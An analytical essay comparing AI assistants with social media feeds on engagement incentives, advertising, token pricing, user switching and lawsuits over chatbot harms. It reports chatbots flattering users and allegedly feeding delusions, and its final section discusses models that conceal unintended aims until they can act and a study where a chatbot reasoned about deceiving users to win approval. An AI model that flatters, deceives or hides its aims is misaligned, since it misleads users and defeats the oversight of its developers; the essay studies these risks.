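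The question a company asks users may matter as much as its timing. In Kirk's experiment, participants rated warmer chatbots as more engaging but not more helpful. Counting return visits could reward attachment even after people had stopped enjoying the conversations. Asking about general quality might not work much better, because Cheng's participants rated flattering advice as higher quality. Flattery would be less likely to improve the answers to a more specific question, such as whether the user had made up with her sister.

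Such answers would also be hard to collect. Few people respond to surveys, and those who do may not remember a month later which conversation affected their decision. By then, the company may have replaced the model they talked to.

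## How AI assistants differ from social media feeds

The table compares the six cases. The last column measures time from the start of the optimization, except for Instagram, where it measures from the 2019 body image slides.

| Case | Signal optimized | Effect on use | Strength of harm evidence | What corrected it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2018 ranking | Comments, reshares and reactions | Slowed the decline in comments, but gains faded by 2019 | Good for the spread of divisive and false posts, weak for polarization | Staff research and outside criticism, in part | 2 years 8 months |
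| YouTube's 2012 ranking | Watch time | Daily viewing grew about tenfold in four years | Good for the spread of borderline videos, weak for mass radicalization | YouTube's own change, after a boycott and bad press | Almost 7 years |
| X's ranked feed | Replies, likes and reposts | Higher with ranking on | Good for angrier posts and some changed opinions, weak for affective polarization | Nothing so far | Not corrected |
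| Instagram | Engagement of several kinds | Ranking's effect is unknown for teenagers | Moderate for a small average harm from the app, weak for ranking | State lawsuits, in part | Almost 7 years |
| Chai's and Meta's chatbots | Continued conversation, and which reply annotators found more engaging | Rose in most tests | Weak, because neither company reported on users' welfare | No known correction | Not corrected |
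| GPT-4o's April 2025 update | Thumbs ratings, among other rewards | Users were likelier to return each day | Strong for flattery, weak for mental illness | Public ridicule and OpenAI's rollback | Days, though a milder version stayed until 2026 |

There is no sign that any of these companies made its correction because users were leaving. People who expect more from assistants argue that companies sell assistants differently and that users can more easily tell when an assistant fails.

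### Who pays for an assistant

The large social platforms sell their users' attention to advertisers, while AI companies still get most of their revenue from the people and businesses that use their models. Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). About 83 percent came from customers who pay by usage, and 17 percent from subscriptions. OpenAI depends more on individuals. Early in 2026, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said about 60 percent of revenue came from consumers and 40 percent from businesses, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*.

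Business customers have little use for flattery. An employee may enjoy hearing that her report is brilliant, but her employer pays for the assistant and bears the consequences if the report is bad. The largest customers also have power over the developer, because losing one of them would hurt it far more than losing a single user would hurt Facebook. Two customers each supplied 12 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $550 million, and many of the largest have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

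But a developer often sells the same model to businesses and to the public. OpenAI kept offering a flattering version of GPT-4o to the public partly because of its coding skill, which business customers want. Subscriptions from individuals are an even weaker safeguard, since some users cancelled theirs because OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026. It limited the test to logged-in American adults on the free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription (OpenAI, 2026). The company has since expanded the ads to other countries, but *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported in December that people on the other plans still saw none.

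OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that they appear separately, labeled as sponsored. OpenAI chooses each ad partly by matching it to the current conversation and the user's past chats. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

By the end of August, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users and its ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* put ad revenue at about 2.5 percent of OpenAI's total. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October.

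By November, OpenAI's annualised ad revenue had reached $2 billion, about 4 percent of a total near $50 billion, based on figures from Gupta in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*. Friar also gave a figure of $3 billion, but she annualised the sales of a single day, Cyber Monday, and warned that it would take time for that to become the normal rate.

At the August rate, OpenAI's ads earned only about $1 a year per weekly user, while a Plus subscriber pays $240 a year. OpenAI would have gained as much by persuading 1 in 240 users to newly subscribe to Plus. For now, it has a much stronger financial reason to make people want the paid product than to keep free users talking.

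Chatbot ads also depend less on time spent than feed ads do. According to Asianet Newsable, about 26 percent of ChatGPT's answers carry an ad, and the ads appear when the user seems to be looking for something to buy. A user might see an ad right after one question about dishwashers but none during an hour-long conversation about loneliness. That hour still has commercial value, because OpenAI can use past chats to choose later ads, and people who consult ChatGPT about everything will also consult it about purchases.

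Northwestern University researchers Brady and Finkel argue in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that OpenAI's promise about its answers doesn't address their main concern. They worry less about an advertiser changing a particular reply than about a company that depends on attention gradually designing its product to hold more of it. OpenAI could keep ads away from every answer and still train ChatGPT to prolong conversations.

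Anthropic gave the same reason for refusing ads. Its *Claude is a space to think* said that even ads kept separate from Claude's replies would encourage the company to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, although the most useful conversation might be a short one. The company also expected such incentives to grow once introduced. Its pledge rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on replies, and product placements that users didn't ask for, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free*.

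Refusing ads costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic also used the subject in its marketing, and both companies advertised during the Super Bowl. It isn't clear that customers will reward the pledge. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports a survey in which most people were willing to put up with ads in exchange for free access.

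OpenAI released its most flattering update more than nine months before ChatGPT carried its first ad. Competition for users and training on their approval were enough to produce that flattery without the advertising that Brady and Finkel blame. Ads would strengthen the incentive to flatter users, but subscription companies already have it, so a company can't remove it just by refusing ads.

### What heavy use costs

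A social media company spends almost nothing to show one more post. An AI company runs a large model for every reply, so customers who pay a flat fee can cost more than they bring in. If a subscription is $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent, a subscriber who gets 20 replies a day costs it $6 a month, which leaves $14. One who gets 100 a day costs it $30, a loss of $10. The company wants both to renew, but it would be better off if the second one used the assistant less.

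High running costs distinguish AI assistants from social media feeds, and they have affected what OpenAI sells. Sora, its video-generation app, cost an estimated $15 million a day to run. OpenAI closed it in early 2026 as it cut back on side projects and concentrated on business and coding customers.

However, few subscriptions charge a purely flat fee. OpenAI limits how much subscribers can use its models and sells them extra credits. When it launched GPT-6.2 in November 2026, a billing error gave most users a discount. Once OpenAI had corrected the error, subscribers would reach their limits on its GPT-6.2 Astra model 40 percent faster. Gupta points out that this could lead heavy users to buy credits or move to a more expensive plan. OpenAI can therefore profit from subscribers who badly want to continue after reaching their limits.

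Cost may also discourage uses that don't need limiting. A coding job can take a model hours, while a comforting reply to a lonely person may be 50 words long, so a company trying to save on computing would have more reason to limit the coding.

On the tiers with ads, an extra reply is profitable when it brings in more ad revenue than it costs. If a quarter of replies carry an ad and each reply costs 0.2 cents, an ad has to earn 0.8 cents to break even. If computing costs fall by half, it has to earn only 0.4 cents. ChatGPT's free tier could therefore become more like a feed even if OpenAI never changed its policy on ads.

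### When longer answers earn more

Anthropic's customers spend mostly on metered use, and the company expects this to continue. AI developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge for both the text a model reads and the text it writes, so they earn more from a wordy model than from a concise one.

Suppose the price is $10 per million tokens and a model writes 100 million answers a day. If the average answer grows from 300 tokens to 900, revenue rises from $300,000 a day to $900,000, or by $219 million a year. Part of the increase pays for the extra computing, and the company keeps the rest. If a company trained its model on thumbs-up ratings, which Meta found to favor long answers, the answers would gradually get longer without anyone planning it, and per-token pricing would give the company little reason to stop this.

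Business customers of AI assistants can protect themselves better than social media users can, because they see the bill and can compare what two models cost for the same job. They will find it harder to tell whether a job that took 50,000 tokens could have taken 20,000, especially if all the models on the market have become wordier.

The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports, from Anthropic's own figures, that for every $100 customers spent on Claude a year earlier, the same customers were spending about $900 by September 2026, even counting those who cut back or left. Most of this growth very likely came from work the customers valued. But a rising bill is ambiguous in the same way as the empty bowl of potato chips in Kleinberg's model, because the seller can't tell from it how much the customer needed.

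### Which mistakes users notice

People who use assistants for work will often find out when an answer was wrong. Some answers are easy to check, but others are what economists call credence goods. A buyer can't judge the quality of a credence good even after using it, as with a car repair that may not have been necessary.

| Task | What reveals a mistake | When |
|---|---|---|
| Code that crashes | An error message | Within seconds |
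| Code with a security flaw | A break-in | Months later, or never |
| Booking a flight | No seat at the airport | Weeks later |
| Advice about a symptom | The illness gets worse | Days or years later |
| A verdict on a quarrel | Often nothing | Perhaps never |

If the user rates the answers the same day, she will know only about the crash. For the other tasks, she will be rating how convincing the answer sounded.

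In a lawsuit against OpenAI, a Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The court has not yet tested his claims. If they are accurate, he discovered the mistake far too late for any rating to prevent the harm.

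Developers can also train models on checkable tasks without asking people to rate the answers. They can reward a coding model when its program passes a set of tests, and flattery won't help it pass. But a program can pass every test and still contain a security flaw.

The share of an assistant's use that is checkable therefore matters. OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten of the teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The same teenager may ask about both algebra and her weight, so the figure doesn't show how many also ask for personal advice. Anthropic's analysis of its own conversations found that a significant share involved sensitive or deeply personal subjects.

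OpenAI also says that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, far below the two-hour limit that Meta accepted for Instagram and Facebook. The low average counts in OpenAI's favor, but a small group of teenagers could still be using ChatGPT enough to cause concern. If 95 percent spent 10 minutes a day and the rest spent 100, the average would be 14.5 minutes.

### How easily users can leave

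A student may stay on Instagram because her friends are there, but an AI assistant works just as well for her if all her friends use a different one. She can leave without them. Businesses can leave easily too. Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

Customers seem to use this freedom. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, a slowdown for the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' in practical quality. He says people disliked three Claude Opus releases in a row while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Others blame the season. If thezvi is right, customers reacted to a difference in quality within months, much faster than users reacted to anything in the social media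 cases.

When customers can switch easily, a company has to give them more of what they want. This helps them when they want working code. But when they want agreement, a rival can win them over with a more agreeable model, and a company that makes its model more candid risks losing them. Weak network effects would then speed up the harm, because users could leave before they got used to the candid version.

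Switching is also becoming harder in other ways. An assistant with a memory may know about a user's job, her health, her children and the novel she is writing. Suppose a rival would be worth $5 a month more to her, but teaching the rival all this would take five hours of her time, worth $20 an hour. She would need 20 months to recover the $100, so her current company could let its product fall almost $5 a month behind the rival's and may well keep her. If she could take her memory file with her, the company would lose most of this protection from competition.

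Users can't transfer their attachment to a chatbot to another company by exporting a file. The people who petitioned to keep GPT-4o were at least partly in the same position as the student on Instagram, except that they would be leaving the chatbot itself rather than a group of friends.

### Who is liable for a chatbot's words

Section 230 shields platforms from liability for users' posts, but a chatbot's reply comes from the company's own model. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* therefore expects this defense to be much weaker for AI companies. A company could argue that its model only combines what other people wrote in the training data, but this argument is hard to maintain when the reply is new text that copies nobody in particular.

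In 2023, Sam Altman appeared to distance AI companies from broad reliance on Section 230 in response to a senator's question. The same year, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument that the law may not cover what AI models generate, though neither remark settles the question.

AI companies have relied more on the First Amendment, and courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as speech. One view is that a model only calculates which word is likely to come next, so it has no message of its own. The opposing view is that people read its output for the same reasons they read human writing. Even if the output is speech, a court may allow a claim about the product's design, as the Los Angeles judge did when she upheld the verdict against Instagram and YouTube in June 2026.

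A federal court in Florida took a similar approach to a chatbot. In October 2024, a mother sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes Character.ai, over her son's suicide. The companies argued that product liability law didn't apply because the chatbot was a service. The court let the case go ahead because the complaint was about features such as the lack of age checks, according to *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* (Moody's). In October 2026, OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT is not a product, as part of its request that another Florida court dismiss three suits over a mass shooting (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

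Other cases are at an early stage. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. A California court consolidated a suit by his mother's estate with a dozen other cases against OpenAI. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a suit by Soelberg's own estate to continue at the same time, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths.

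States have begun to sue as well. Florida went first, in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits on October 14. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarizes the states' theory that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents about their conversations with it. The states want penalties and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. None has yet proved its claims, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) points out. OpenAI says it already has protections for children and wants rules that apply to the whole industry, much as Meta did when it made its strictest limits conditional on what its rivals did.

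These suits were filed about 18 months after the GPT-4o update. Most of the states that sued Meta did so about four years after the body image slides, which were secret for nearly half that time. Lawyers can now copy the social media cases. They also have better evidence, because a plaintiff can read a chatbot's exact words to a jury instead of arguing about the effect of thousands of posts in a feed. The plaintiff must still prove that those words caused the harm to a person who may already have been ill.

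Liability can also cover harm to people whom market pressure does not protect. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reprints a complaint in which a woman says that GPT-4o fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. She says OpenAI's automated system had deactivated his account for weapons-related activity, and an employee restored it the next day. Because she is suing as his victim rather than as a customer, her losses would not appear in OpenAI's retention figures.

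The law deals poorly with harm that is small and widespread. If a million people each become slightly surer that they were right in a quarrel, none of them has a case worth bringing. Courts are best suited to rare disasters, and only after they have happened.

### An adviser that writes for one person

Assistants could be worse than feeds in some respects. On Facebook, publishers and political parties had to learn what the ranking rewarded before they could write more of it. A chatbot writes its own text, so it can produce whatever its training rewards as soon as it is released.

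An AI assistant can draw on more than a record of clicks. People often tell it directly what they fear and what they hope is true, and it can change its approach after every reply. Brady and Finkel add that chatbots speak in the first person and that users trust them in a way they never trusted a Facebook feed.

In *Three Lessons from the Social Media Era for the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Gonca Gürsun writes that a feed contains many competing voices, while an assistant combines them into one. If two people ask what happened in the news, each may get an account with a different emphasis and moral, without knowing that the other exists.

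Getting information from a single AI assistant can also be better than getting it from a crowd of social media users. Brady and Finkel acknowledge that chatbots have reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they cite a Financial Times article reporting that language models favor mainstream science more than social media does. They object that the successful chatbots were instructed to challenge people with evidence, and that a chatbot designed to hold attention would do the opposite. That is a fair reason not to generalize from those experiments. But their claim that ads will make ChatGPT's answers more flattering or more partisan is a prediction, and they have no evidence that this has happened.

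Conversations with an assistant are also private, whereas researchers could study recommendations on X and YouTube without the companies' help. When a chatbot encourages someone's delusion, usually only that person and the company can read the exchange, and the person may see nothing wrong with it. Outsiders can test a chatbot with invented users, but they will miss problems that appear only with real ones.

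However, once a company accepts that there is a problem, it can fix an assistant faster than a feed. OpenAI replaced the flattering model for everyone in about 24 hours. Facebook could change its ranking weights just as quickly, but that wouldn't undo what political parties had already learned about attacking each other.

### A model that conceals its aims

The harms in all six cases left visible traces, such as angry posts in a feed or flattery in a transcript. Companies overlooked or accepted these harms because users liked the product or didn't notice its effects on them, but a better survey or a longer experiment could have measured much of the damage.

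Many AI safety researchers are more worried that training might give a model aims its developers didn't intend, and that the model might conceal them by behaving well until it had an opportunity to act on them. Until then, its users would get correct code and sensible advice, and they would be right to rate it highly.

An A/B test can't detect a model with hidden aims if, for now, it behaves exactly like a model without them in every conversation. With 500,000 users in each group, a company comparing the two could detect a difference of about 0.1 minutes of use a day. With 50 million in each group, it could detect about 0.01. But a larger sample doesn't help here, because the true difference in minutes, ratings, retention and revenue is zero.

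Nobody can look up a language model's aims in the billions of numbers that make it work. Facebook's engineers, by contrast, had chosen how much weight the feed gave the angry reaction and could look up that weight, although the company kept it from the public.

In the nearest case, a chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues described deceiving users only in its written reasoning. The deception still served the goal the researchers had trained for, the user's approval, and it changed the replies in ways a careful reader could catch. A model with aims unrelated to its training goal might leave no such evidence in its replies.

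Business customers would have a lot to lose from a model like this, but they are hardly better able to detect it. A bank can check whether a model has processed a thousand loan applications correctly, but it can't infer from them what the model would do with control of the bank's accounts. In this respect, even work that is very easy to check is a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it.

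Muppidi and Hirsch report that 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing to sell shares cover risks, including that AI models could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Thezvi complains that the filing mentions this danger only briefly and treats most problems of alignment (whether a model's aims match what its developers intend) as ordinary engineering. Customers increased their spending about ninefold in the year before the filing, but that growth is not evidence of whether the danger is real.

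A company can still act on a danger that its usage figures don't show. The Indian Express reports, citing the filing, that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. The eight states want a court to restrict OpenAI's work on models that can improve themselves unless the company can ensure that those models share human values. To meet that condition, OpenAI would need a way to test a model's goals, which data on how people use ChatGPT would not provide.
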